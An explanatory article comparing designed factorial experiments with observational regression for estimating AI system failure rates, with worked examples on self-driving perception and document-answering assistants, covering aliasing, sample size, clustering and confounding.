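# Experimental design versus observational regression for characterising failure rates of AI systems

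## Failure rates, operating conditions and the two ways to study them

The failure rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how often it does not do what the task requires, measured as a share of runs or as a number of failures per mile or hour. The rate changes with operating conditions. A self-driving car may hand control back to its driver more often in rain than in dry weather, and a chatbot that answers well from a clean document may answer badly from a poor scan of it. There are two broad ways to measure such differences. One is a planned experiment, in which testers run the system under combinations of conditions that they chose beforehand and count the failures. The other is to fit a regression, a statistical model that relates failures to the recorded conditions, to existing results such as road-test records or past evaluations.

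### What counts as a failure, and out of how many

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended functions under expected conditions. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) adopt this definition but find that it needs some adapting for AI. A car can keep driving after many software failures, so several studies of road tests in California count disengagements, when the car leaves autonomous mode and the driver takes over. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) point out that other researchers instead count errors in the car's perception system. The two counts can differ widely for the same vehicle. For a chatbot, Zheng and colleagues think that elapsed time may mean little and that the overall error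 rate is the better measure.

Every failure rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of miles, hours or runs during which a failure could have occurred. Hong and colleagues suggest miles driven for vehicles and the number of calls for an algorithm. For example, twelve disengagements in 8,000 miles make a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Some well-known collections of AI failures lack this denominator. The AI Incident Database, which gathers cases mainly from news stories, held 878 incidents when Zheng and colleagues described it. They warn that nobody can derive the probability of an incident from it, because the number of deployed systems is unknown and some incidents go unreported.

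An operating condition is a circumstance under which the system runs, such as rain, the format of a prompt or the tools available to a language model. A factor is a condition that a study varies or records, and its levels are the values it takes. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the example of temperature, with levels of -40, 72 and 125 degrees Fahrenheit. A cell is one combination of levels of all the factors. If a vehicle study has two factors, weather (dry or rain) and light (day or night), it has four cells, and rain at night is one of them.

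One language-model example is an assistant that answers staff questions from a fixed collection of documents, a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. One factor might be file quality (created digitally or poorly scanned), and another might be whether the question contains a typing error. Each question is one run, and the exposure is the number of questions. A failure is an answer that reviewers judge unsatisfactory. Not answering is not always a failure, because O'Brien would score "I don't know" as a success when the collection does not contain the information.

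A confounder is something that influences both which condition occurs and whether the system fails. Suppose the archive department works mostly from poor scans and also asks harder questions than other departments. In the assistant's records, poor scans will look more harmful than they are. A confounder can also make a condition look less harmful than it is, as rain would if a car company let only its newest and best software drive in it.

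### Assigning the conditions, or taking them as they came

The experimenter decides which condition each run gets. In the document example, she might ask the assistant each of 200 questions four times, using the digital file and the scan, each with and without a typing error, for 800 runs in all. The archive department's hard questions are then asked equally often with both kinds of file, so their difficulty can no longer make the scans look worse.

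A tester cannot vary every factor. The US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the operational tests of major military systems, trains staff to sort the candidate factors by how much they probably matter, how often their levels occur in operation and how hard they are to control. According to the training slides in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), testers can then vary a factor on purpose, hold it constant, or let it vary and record its value. The slides also require runs to be in random order. If a crew fires all its short-range shots first, its improvement with practice will make long-range shots look easier than they are.

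A log records runs whose conditions the analyst did not assign, whether the runs come from field use or past evaluations. O'Brien describes the procedure for unscripted "free play" in military tests. Observers tag each result with the conditions that happened to apply, and the tags become the explanatory variables in a regression.

Where each run either fails or does not, Zheng and colleagues name logistic regression among the most common choices. It works with the odds of failure, that is, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing:

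log(odds of failure) = b0 + b1 × scan + b2 × typo

Here "scan" equals 1 for a poor scan and 0 for a digital file, and "typo" is coded the same way. The coefficient b1 is the difference in log-odds of failure between scans and digital files among questions with the same "typo" value. Raising *e* to the power b1 gives an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of failure rates. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of questions from digital files and 20% from scans. The odds are 0.053 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4.75, although the failure rate has only quadrupled. The same odds ratio also implies different changes in the failure rate at different starting points. For harder questions, where the assistant fails on 40% from digital files, an odds ratio of 4.75 implies a 76% failure rate from scans, a rise of 36 percentage points instead of 15.

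Counts of failures over some amount of exposure call for Poisson regression:

log(expected failures) = log(miles) + c0 + c1 × rain + c2 × night

The first term makes the expected number of failures proportional to the miles driven. Raising *e* to the power c1 gives the ratio of the failure rate in rain to the rate in dry weather at the same time of day. A ratio of 1.5 means 50% more failures per mile in rain.

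Hong and colleagues apply a related model to Californian test records from December 2017 to November 2019. Each car's disengagement rate is its mileage multiplied by a baseline rate per 1,000 miles, which can change over the two years. The baseline fell for Waymo, Cruise and PonyAI, which Hong and colleagues interpret as improving reliability, and stayed level for Zoox, which they interpret as little improvement. Better software would lower the baseline, but so would easier routes, and the model cannot distinguish between them because it has no term for road or weather.

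Both formulas also work for designed experiments. The DOT&E slides, for example, propose logistic regression for a planned test of a military broadcast network, in which testers fixed the number of runs in every cell beforehand. When conditions are randomly assigned, b1 estimates the effect of the scan, but with data from a log it compares runs that are similar on the recorded factors, and any unrecorded confounder can still bias the estimate.

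With both methods, the confidence intervals for pass-or-fail results will also be misleading if the trials are not independent and interchangeable. O'Brien notes that the usual statistics assume both properties. Trials are not independent if a chatbot still has earlier questions in its context window (the text it takes into account when it answers), and they are not interchangeable if the questions are of different kinds.

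### Three questions that look like one

"How often does it fail?" can mean at least three things. The assistant in the earlier example fails on 5% of questions about digital files and 20% of questions about scans. We assume here that nine in ten questions are about digital files.

Its failure rate in present use is 6.5% (nine tenths of 5% plus one tenth of 20%). An analyst with a complete log can calculate this by dividing failures by total uses, without any regression. An experiment with equal numbers of runs in each cell would instead give an overall average of 12.5%. To estimate the present rate from the experiment, the analyst must weight each cell's failure rate by its share of actual use. These shares make up the operational profile, and they have to come from records of use.

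How much a scan changes the failure rate is a separate question. In this example the change is 15 percentage points, however many scans the office has. Measuring it requires a fair comparison, in which only the file changes. Confounders can bias that comparison, which is why an experiment is worth the effort here.

At a second office, six questions in ten concern scans. If the failure rate within each cell is the same there, the assistant will fail 14% of the time. The rates may not carry over, because the second office may ask harder questions, or scans may do more harm in combination with some other condition (an interaction). The calculation would then need rates for finer cells than these two.

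US Navy tests of mine detection on Virginia-class submarines illustrate the difference between these questions. The average probability of detecting a mine beyond a critical range was lower in a follow-on test than in the initial one because the two minefields contained different mixes of mines. DOT&E's slides break the results down by eight types of mine and show that the performance of the chin-mounted sonar, which the Navy had recently upgraded, had not changed significantly between the tests. There may still have been a small real change, but anyone who had looked only at the averages would have searched for a fault in the sonar.

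A test plan can address more than one of these questions. In the broadcast-network test, three factors combined to give twelve cells. The testers planned 25 runs in each of four cells and five in each of the other eight, to match the use they expected. The average over all 140 runs is therefore weighted towards expected use. The cells with five runs still allow some comparison, though five pass-or-fail runs give little evidence about a cell's failure rate.

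### What each method costs

Observational data are cheap for someone who already has a log. The log may contain far more runs than any test budget would buy, and they come from real users or real roads. For everyone else, the data can be very expensive. Hong and colleagues describe field data as usually costly and slow to collect, and companies as reluctant to share them. The Californian vehicle records are a rare public exception. For algorithms, experiments are usually cheaper than field data, since most algorithms run on computing power that statisticians already have. A researcher who wants to know how typing errors affect a language model can often run the experiment in less time than it would take to negotiate access to a company's logs.

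Logs also contain little data on conditions that are rare in use. If it rarely rains where the cars drive, even a very large log holds few rainy miles, but an experimenter can choose to test more of them.

Experiments need more runs as they cover more factors. Testing every combination of ten factors with two levels each takes 1,024 runs, before any repeats. O'Brien warns that even the simplest document assistant soon has more factors than anyone can test. In its slides, DOT&E calls it a common myth that the size of a test must grow exponentially with the number of factors, because modern designs run only a planned subset of the combinations. Both are partly right, because the subset saves runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart (aliasing). Measuring something finer than pass or fail also saves runs. For example, DOT&E replaces "did the detector find the chemical agent within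 a minute?" with the time until detection, which yields more information from each run.

Realism is harder to achieve. Laboratory conditions may differ from those in the field, as Zheng and colleagues note, and a simulator adds further errors. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Fremont and colleagues compared simulated driving tests with the same tests run with a real car on a track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of the safe ones remained safe. Even a track is more controlled than a public road.

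### From weapons tests to language models

Much of the present argument comes from military testing, which took up designed experiments fairly late. *Implementing Design and Analysis of Experiments in the US Department of Defense*, from IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, reports that there was until recently no standard methodology for testing military systems. In February 2009 the technical heads of the services' test agencies met with two experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the agencies' commanders endorsed the result in a memorandum of agreement, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009). The memorandum recommends seriously considering designed experiments in every test programme, but cautions that they will not necessarily reduce the resources a test needs.

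DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) turned the endorsement into criteria for judging test plans. The director looked for a stated goal, quantitative measures of the outcome, the factors with their levels, a method for varying them, and figures for statistical confidence and power (the chance that the test detects a real effect). By June 2013 all the agencies had adopted the practice to varying degrees, but in DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) the director told the Navy's test force that he was concerned it was not complying with the intent.

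No such office oversaw AI research. Hong and colleagues observed in 2021 that test planners for AI systems had made little use of experimental design, and Zheng and colleagues still found it uncommon in the AI literature in 2025. The two papers share several authors, so the second provides little independent confirmation. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army's evaluation centre, similarly sees a gap between how universities and companies test language models and the standard that the Pentagon set in 2009 and 2010 and restated in 2024.

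O'Brien surveys the factors that a tester of language-model systems might vary or record. User factors include expertise and time pressure. Prompts may contain jargon, typing errors, or a false assertion that the model has to contradict. False assertions are useful to include because training on human feedback tends to make models agree with people. Documents differ in scan quality, columns, tables and footnotes, and the collection as a whole may contain obsolete or irrelevant files. Answers differ in how many sources the system must combine. The tester should keep the system itself, meaning the model and the software around it, fixed during one test and repeat the test after updates. If another language model grades the answers, its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. O'Brien reports no test results, so her survey suggests factors to test but doesn't show which matter most.

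The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that designed experiments might characterise the average performance of machine-learning systems, but concludes that they tend to overestimate how predictable these systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. Designed experiments rely on interpolation between the tested points, and a machine-learning model's output can change sharply after a tiny change of input. To find the worst behaviour, the guidebook recommends a deliberate search for failures. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to regression on logs, because a fitted curve also interpolates between observations.

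O'Brien considers both experiments and observation essential for planning tests and for analysing them afterwards, including searching for the cause of an unexpected failure. A tester can assign some factors, such as a scan or a typing error, but can only record others, such as a user's ten years in the job.

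## What a factorial experiment can estimate

Suppose testers run a car's perception system in a simulator where they can switch rain and darkness on and off. Each run puts a pedestrian in front of the car, and the run is a failure if the system does not detect the pedestrian. The testers do not know the true failure rates, which are:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 2% |
| Rain | 2% | 9% |

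A full factorial experiment includes all four cells, and this one has the same number of runs in each. After enough runs, the observed rates will be close to the true ones, so the true rates show what the experiment estimates.

### Main effects and the interaction

Rain raises the failure rate by 1 percentage point during the day and by 7 points at night. Its main effect is the average of the two:

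main effect of rain = [(2 − 1) + (9 − 2)] / 2 = 4 points

The main effect of night is also 4 points, because the rate rises from 1% to 2% in dry weather and from 2% to 9% in rain. The interaction is the effect of rain at night minus its effect by day:

interaction = (9 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6 points

Many textbooks halve this number. The course notes *Statistical Modelling*, for instance, define an interaction as half the difference between two simple effects (a simple effect is the effect of one factor at a fixed level of the other), which makes it 3 points here. Halving makes the interaction a difference between two-cell averages, as each main effect is. The main effect of rain is the average of the two rainy cells minus the average of the two dry ones. The halved interaction is the average of the dry day and the rainy night (5%) minus the average of the other two cells (2%).

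A tester who had varied one factor at a time would have missed the interaction, because she would never have run the system on a rainy night. Starting from the dry day at 1%, she would have found that rain adds 1 point and night adds 1 point, and she would have predicted 3% for a rainy night. The true rate is 9%, and her error of 6 points is the interaction.

The main effect of 4 points is an average over day and night runs, which the testers chose to split equally, so it is not the effect in either condition. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a guideline for clinical trials, recommends that researchers specify how their definition of an effect handles the other factors. The overall average of 3.5% also weights all cells equally, so it needs reweighting to the operational profile before it describes the failure rate on the road.

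Regression software can report different numbers for "the effect of rain" from the same data. If rain and night are coded as 0 or 1, the four rates fit this equation:

failure rate in % = 1 + 1 × rain + 1 × night + 6 × rain × night

The coefficient of rain is then its effect by day, which is 1 point. If the codes are −0.5 and +0.5, the coefficients become 4 for rain, 4 for night and 6 for the interaction. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) recommends this coding for estimating average effects, but adds that the effect in a baseline category is sometimes more useful.

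Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale, so a claim that they "do not interact" means little unless the researcher names the scale. Compared with a dry day, rain alone doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and so does night alone. If the two doublings combined, the rainy night would have a rate of 4%. That would be no interaction in ratios but an interaction of 1 percentage point in differences, because adding the two increases gives only 3%. The true rate of 9% is an interaction on either scale, and in a logistic regression it appears as an odds ratio of about 2.4 for the product term. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, work through pass-or-fail outcomes using differences, ratios and odds ratios.

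### What assignment and random order remove

On a real road, traffic and darkness can confound the effect of rain. In the simulator, only the testers decide which runs are rainy. If they run every scene in all four cells, the wet and dry runs contain the same streets and pedestrians.

If experimenters can use each scene only once, they can randomly assign scenes to cells. The cells will then differ somewhat by chance, but confidence intervals account for this. Random assignment also balances unrecorded scene features on average.

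Assigning the conditions protects against changes over time, such as the firing crew's improvement with practice, only if the runs are also in random order. Suppose a fault in the simulator's graphics raises every failure rate by 1 point halfway through the test. Testers who ran all the dry cells before the rainy ones would measure a rain effect of 5 points instead of 4. In random order, the fault would raise all four rates by about half a point and, on average, leave the differences between them unchanged.

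This matters for commercial language models because the supplier can change the system during a test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded responses from its model Claude between August and early September 2025. A tester who had given Claude clean documents in July and poor scans in late August might have blamed the scans for errors that the bugs caused.

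Requesting the same model throughout may not be enough to hold the system constant. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and two related products. The interface through which developers call the model directly was not affected, so the trouble lay in the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code through which a language model runs.

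Random order turns such a change into noise. Testers can remove much of the noise by running all four cells for one scene within a few minutes, in random order, before moving on to the next scene. Statisticians call this blocking.

### Every run counts for every factor

With 4,000 runs, the testers can assign 1,000 to each cell. They estimate the effect of rain by comparing the 2,000 rainy runs with the 2,000 dry ones, and the effect of night by comparing night runs with day runs from the same 4,000. To compare groups of the same size, a one-factor-at-a-time test would need 2,000 runs each on dry days, rainy days and dry nights, or 6,000 in total, and would include no rainy nights.

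Medical researchers use factorial trials for the same reason. According to *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*, a trial of two treatments may need no more patients than a trial of one if the treatments do not interact and the researchers are looking for effects of the same size. If the factors in the AI experiment interact, comparing 2,000 runs with 2,000 is still fair, but it estimates the 4-point average, which may not be useful.

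When outcomes are pass or fail, each factor also affects how precisely an experiment can measure the effects of the others. Walter and Belo find that the power to detect one treatment's effect depends on how effective the other treatment is. In the perception example, failures are more common at night, so results vary more at night than by day. The two night cells therefore contribute more than three quarters of the variance in the estimated main effect of rain.

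The saving grows with the number of factors. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on the feedback that health services receive from national clinical audits. The researchers varied six features of the feedback, with two versions of each, among 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. Each combination of features went to about 20 people, but for any one feature the researchers could compare two groups of about 319 people.

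### Running only some of the cells

Six features with two versions each make 64 combinations, and the ENACT researchers used only 32 of them, for logistical reasons. This was a half-fraction, the simplest kind of fractional factorial. Its drawback is aliasing, which is easiest to see in a small case.

Let the testers add a third factor to their simulator that has no effect at all, namely whether the car's radio is on. There are now eight cells, and to save work they run four. They write + for rain, night and radio on, and − for dry, day and radio off. Then they keep the cells in which the product of the three signs is positive:

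| Rain | Night | Radio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 9% |
| + | − | − | 2% |
| − | + | − | 2% |
| − | − | + | 1% |

The selection looks fair because each factor has a plus in two cells and a minus in two, and every pair of factors appears in all four combinations. The estimates for rain and night are both 4 points, which is correct. But the failure rate averages 5% in the two cells with the radio on and 2% in the two with it off, so the radio appears to add 3 points.

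Those 3 points are the rain-night interaction in its halved form. The radio is on in exactly the two cells that count as positive in the interaction, the dry day and the rainy night, so no calculation on these four cells can separate the two effects. More runs per cell would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be wrong. The testers assigned every condition and may well have randomised the order, but their choice of cells confounded the radio with the interaction.

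A model with three main effects fits the four cells perfectly, but it predicts an impossible failure rate of −2% on a dry day with the radio off, which is a warning sign that the model is wrong. If the failure rates were higher, the same mistake would not produce an impossible prediction.

Running the other four cells fixes the problem. In those cells, the radio is on during rainy days and dry nights, and it appears to lower the failure rate by 3 points. Averaging the two estimates, +3 and −3, gives the correct answer of zero, as the full factorial does.

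NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* shows how to find aliases in advance with algebra. If the columns of signs are labelled 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the cells with a positive product means that 123 = I, where I is a column of plus signs. Any column multiplied by itself also gives I, so multiplying both sides by 3 gives 12 = 3. The column for the third factor is therefore identical to the column for the interaction of the other two. Likewise, 1 = 23 and 2 = 13. The estimate for rain therefore also contains the night-radio interaction, and it was correct only because that interaction is zero. NIST calls the assumption that such interactions are small "sparsity of effects".

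The equation I = 123 is the design's defining relation. The length of its shortest term (here three factors) is the design's resolution, which statisticians write in Roman numerals. In a resolution III design, at least one main effect shares its column with a two-factor interaction, as the radio does. Resolution IV separates main effects from two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions still share columns with each other. In NIST's example, a quarter-fraction of a six-factor design, 5 = 123 and therefore 15 = 23. Resolution V also separates two-factor interactions from each other, leaving them aliased only with interactions of three or more factors.

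Smaller fractions have more aliases. Keeping one cell in 2^p confounds each effect with 2^p − 1 others (*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, 2026), so each estimate in a quarter-fraction mixes four effects. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, illustrates the extreme case with a chemist who always raises the temperature when she lowers the amount of catalyst, so she cannot tell from her data which of the two changed the yield.

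*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses a resolution V design to study five optional ingredients in the training of small language models. Of the 32 possible combinations, the researchers trained the 16 with an odd number of ingredients, each with two random seeds. Sixteen combinations are just enough to estimate the average, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. The paper cautions that the estimates can be taken at face value only if the higher-order interactions are small, and that a small estimate could conceal two large effects with opposite signs. The design also leaves out the model with none of the ingredients, which the researchers had to treat as a separate comparison.

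Factors with three or four levels fit this scheme less neatly, and researchers often let software choose the cells. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a D-optimal design of 242 configurations of a document-based question-answering system. In a D-optimal design, an algorithm searches for the cells that give the most precise estimates for a model specified beforehand. The researchers ran 167 of the 242, and the missing runs left one four-level factor with only three levels. Two effects in such a design can be partly aliased, meaning that their columns are correlated but not identical. The paper reports no correlation above 0.30 between a three-factor and a two-factor interaction. That rules out severe aliasing between them, though a large three-factor interaction could still distort the estimates slightly.

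DOT&E's *Common Test Designs* recommends full factorials for about three to five factors. For more factors, it describes fractions that can estimate two-way interactions as usually adequate, because a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. The perception example fits that description, since its largest effect is a two-way interaction. It does not meet the stricter assumption behind the four-cell design, that two-way interactions are also negligible. Resolution III is therefore a poor choice wherever conditions might worsen each other's effects, as rain and darkness do.

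A fraction also saves less than it seems to. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* cites a 2023 result by Pashley and Bind that a fraction and a full factorial with the same total number of runs are equally precise if every effect is the same for every unit. The fraction then saves only on the number of different set-ups, which matters a great deal when each one means training a model or fitting out a ship. In a simulator, or with a prompt template, changing the cell takes almost no effort, and 4,000 runs spread over all eight cells estimate the main effects as well as 4,000 runs in four cells, without the aliasing.

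Two-level designs of either kind also cannot show how the failure rate changes between the two levels. If "rain" means 10 millimetres an hour and "dry" means none, the experiment cannot show whether the failure rate climbs steadily in between or jumps at 8 millimetres. DOT&E suggests adding runs at the midpoint to check for curvature. It also warns against expecting causal answers from combinatorial designs, which software testers use to cover many combinations in few runs. These designs find problems efficiently, but the testers then have to investigate the cause of each one separately.

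### How many runs it takes

Comparing rare failures takes many runs. For two groups of independent runs with failure rates p1 and p2, a common approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting that rain raises the daytime failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per group, while detecting the larger increase at night, from 2% to 9%, takes about 160.

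Interactions usually take more runs to estimate than main effects, because their estimate combines the random errors of four cells without averaging them. If N runs are split equally and each cell has standard deviation s, the standard error is 2s/√N for a main effect and 4s/√N for a difference of differences. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* derives both. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard error, so an interaction as large as a main effect needs four times as many runs, and one half as large needs 16 times as many. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample rises from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations.

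Interactions are harder to detect than main effects of the same size, although some researchers believe they are equally easy to detect. The blog post *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) traces this belief to a Penn State web page on misconceptions about factorial experiments. The page correctly states that power is the same for all regression coefficients of the same size if the factors are coded −1 and +1. However, this coding divides a main effect by two and a difference of differences by four, so an interaction must be twice as large as a main effect to have the same coefficient.

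The rule of 16 holds only if the interaction is the size it assumes. In the perception example, the interaction is larger than the main effects, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,140 runs in total, compared with about 640 for the main effect of rain. If the rate on a rainy night were 4% instead of 9%, the interaction would be 1 percentage point and detecting it would take more than 27,000 runs. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* advises medical researchers that they generally cannot design one trial both to evaluate two treatments efficiently and to find out whether they interact. That advice is sound for small interactions, but a tester worried about conditions that are dangerous in combination is looking for large ones, which a moderate factorial experiment can find.

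Testing many effects also produces false alarms. Ten factors have 45 two-way interactions, and at the 5% level about two will look significant even if no interactions exist. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes the standard Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, which work equally well for a list of effects.

A test may also produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n failure-free runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. After 300 runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failure-free runs. Small tests are easy to misread. The system fails in 1% of runs on a dry day, but a tester who makes only 100 such runs has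 a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable here. With no failures, it runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Logistic regression also has trouble with a cell with no failures, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity.

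Testers can choose a sample size by margin of error instead of power. Curtis Miller and Kelly Duffy (2024), in the Test Science Research Document Library, a collection for military testers, recommend this for simulation studies that aim to describe how a system behaves. For example, estimating the dry-day rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs. This approach suits a tester who mainly wants to estimate the failure rate in each cell, rather than test whether two cells differ.

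### Repeating a cell and repeating an item

A replicate is a further run of the same cell. Replicates show how much results vary under the same conditions, which is needed to judge whether a difference between cells is larger than chance would produce. DOT&E nevertheless advises testers with tight budgets to cover more conditions before replicating, and not to drop a factor to make room for replicates. A factorial experiment has some replication built in, because each level of a factor occurs in many cells. When failures are rare, however, a single run per cell gives almost no information about that cell's failure rate.

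Whether a run counts as new depends on what varies between runs. Suppose the testers run each of 300 scenes ten times on a rainy night. They have 3,000 results, but from only 300 scenes. If a pedestrian in dark clothing is hard to see in one run, she will probably be hard to see in the other nine. An image classifier that always gives the same output for the same image is the extreme case, because the nine repeats add no information.

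*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the two sources of variation for AI agents. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent may also behave differently on the same task from one trial to the next. The share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation, ρ. From it one can calculate how much the repeats are worth, using a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

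design effect = 1 + ρ × (repeats per item − 1)

If the correlation ρ between repeats of the same scene is 0.5, ten repeats per scene give a design effect of 5.5. The 3,000 results then carry about as much information as 545 independent ones, and an analyst who treats them all as independent will report a standard error less than half as large as it should be. Repeats also weaken the bound from failure-free runs. If thirty scenes are run ten times each without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% if all 300 runs are independent, but close to 10% if repeats of a scene always agree.

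Related items cause the same problem even if no item occurs twice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the examples of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage and multilingual tests that translate the same question into many languages. It recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as the unit. If scores within a group agree perfectly, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50.

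Using the same items in every cell usually helps. If each scene runs in both rain and dry weather, the testers can calculate a rain effect for each scene and then average over the scenes. Any difficulty a scene has in both kinds of weather cancels out. The scenes are still the unit of analysis, but the comparison may need fewer runs than the 2,300 per group that the formula for independent groups gives.

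Repeating the same item is useful when the aim is to measure consistency. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran each task 2,160 times and compared the variation within cells with the variation between them. It found this comparison misleading on its own, because an agent can complete a run without making a genuine attempt at the task, for instance by using the wrong specialist model. The paper therefore first recorded whether each run was a genuine attempt, then analysed the scores of those that were. This selects runs by their outcome, which can bias the variance estimate, so the paper reports results with and without the selection.

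## What a regression on logs can estimate

Suppose the perception system from the simulator now drives in a town where rain falls mostly at night, and its log holds 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. The true failure rates are the same as in the simulator. To leave chance aside, let the observed rates match them exactly:

| Cell | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
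| Rainy day | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Dry night | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Rainy night | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |

Rain still adds 1 percentage point by day and 7 points at night. The estimate of its overall effect depends on whether the analyst separates day from night and, if she does, on how she combines the two numbers.

### Four answers to "what does rain add?"

In the raw comparison, which pools day and night, 190 of the 2,500 rainy runs failed (7.6%) and 80 of the 7,500 dry runs failed (1.07%), a difference of 6.5 points. An operator who knows only that the next run will be in rain should expect a 7.6% chance of failure, provided that rain still falls mostly at night. But the difference overstates the effect of rain, because 80% of the rainy runs took place at night and only 7% of the dry ones did.

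An analyst who has recorded the time of day can fit a linear regression:

failure rate = a + b × rain + c × night

Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors, and it gives b = 3.8 points. The equation allows rain only one effect, so the method has to average the 1 point and the 7 points. It weights each by the number of runs times the share in rain times the share in dry weather. That makes 467 for day and 400 for night:

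b = (467 × 1 + 400 × 7) / 867 = 3.77

These weights are largest for the hours when wet and dry runs are both plentiful, which improves precision. But they do not match the mix of day and night in the log or in any planned use, so the 3.8 has no practical use in describing the system.

*Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018) proves a general version of this result. The coefficient is a weighted average of the effects on units that had the condition and units that did not, and the smaller group tends to get the larger weight. In the log, rain adds 5.8 points on average for the rainy runs and would add 1.4 points for the dry ones. Rainy runs make up 25% of the log but get 54% of the weight. In Słoczyński's example of a job-training programme, participants were 1.1% of the sample. The regression put the effect on earnings at $794, almost exactly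 the estimate for participants ($796), although the estimate for everyone else was a loss of $4,996. Słoczyński explains that least squares is best at predicting actual outcomes ("what is") rather than the hypothetical outcomes ("what would be") that a causal question concerns.

The third answer, 2.5 points, weights each effect by its share of the log (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7). It is how much the overall failure rate would rise if every run in the log changed from dry to rainy. To calculate it, the analyst adds a rain × night term to the regression, predicts each run's failure rate once with rain and once without, and averages the differences.

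The balanced experiment gives 4.0 points, the plain average of 1 and 7. That suits an operator who plans to drive equally by day and at night. The log can supply this number too, because night is the only confounder in the example and every cell contains some runs. However, the 10,000 logged runs estimate it only about as precisely as 4,300 runs split equally between the cells would.

Other questions require other averages. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) distinguishes what a condition did to the units that had it from what it would do to the rest. For the rainy runs, the average effect of 5.8 points means that rain caused 145 of the 190 failures. For the dry runs, the average effect of 1.4 points means that rain would have caused 105 more failures. An analyst who knows the separate effects by day and at night should report them first, since readers can use them to compute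 whichever average they need.

### The effect of leaving out a factor

If the log did not record the time of day, the analyst would have only the raw 6.5. The omitted-variable formula gives the gap between this number and the regression coefficient:

coefficient without night = coefficient with night + effect of night × difference in the share of night runs

6.53 = 3.77 + 3.77 × 0.733

The second 3.77 is the regression coefficient of night, which equals the coefficient of rain only because the example is symmetrical. The 0.733 is the share of rainy runs that took place at night (0.80) minus the same share for dry runs (0.067).

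The formula follows from substitution. A regression of night on rain gives night = 0.067 + 0.733 × rain, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with rain. Substituting this for night in the longer regression and collecting the rain terms gives a coefficient on rain of 3.77 + 3.77 × 0.733. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this Cochran's formula and stresses that it is pure algebra, so it holds for any data set, even if the regression models the data poorly.

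The bias is the product of the effect of darkness on failures and the difference in how common darkness is between wet and dry weather, so it is zero if either is zero. A balanced experiment makes the difference zero by design.

If the two parts have opposite signs, the bias can reverse the result. Suppose a company's old software fails in 4% of dry runs and 5% of rainy ones, and its new software in 1% and 2%. The company uses the new software for 90% of its rainy runs but only 10% of its dry ones. Rain raises the failure rate of each version by 1 percentage point, yet the overall failure rate is 2.3% in rain and 3.7% in dry weather, a difference of −1.4 points. The formula gives the same difference, 1 + (−3) × 0.8 = −1.4. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

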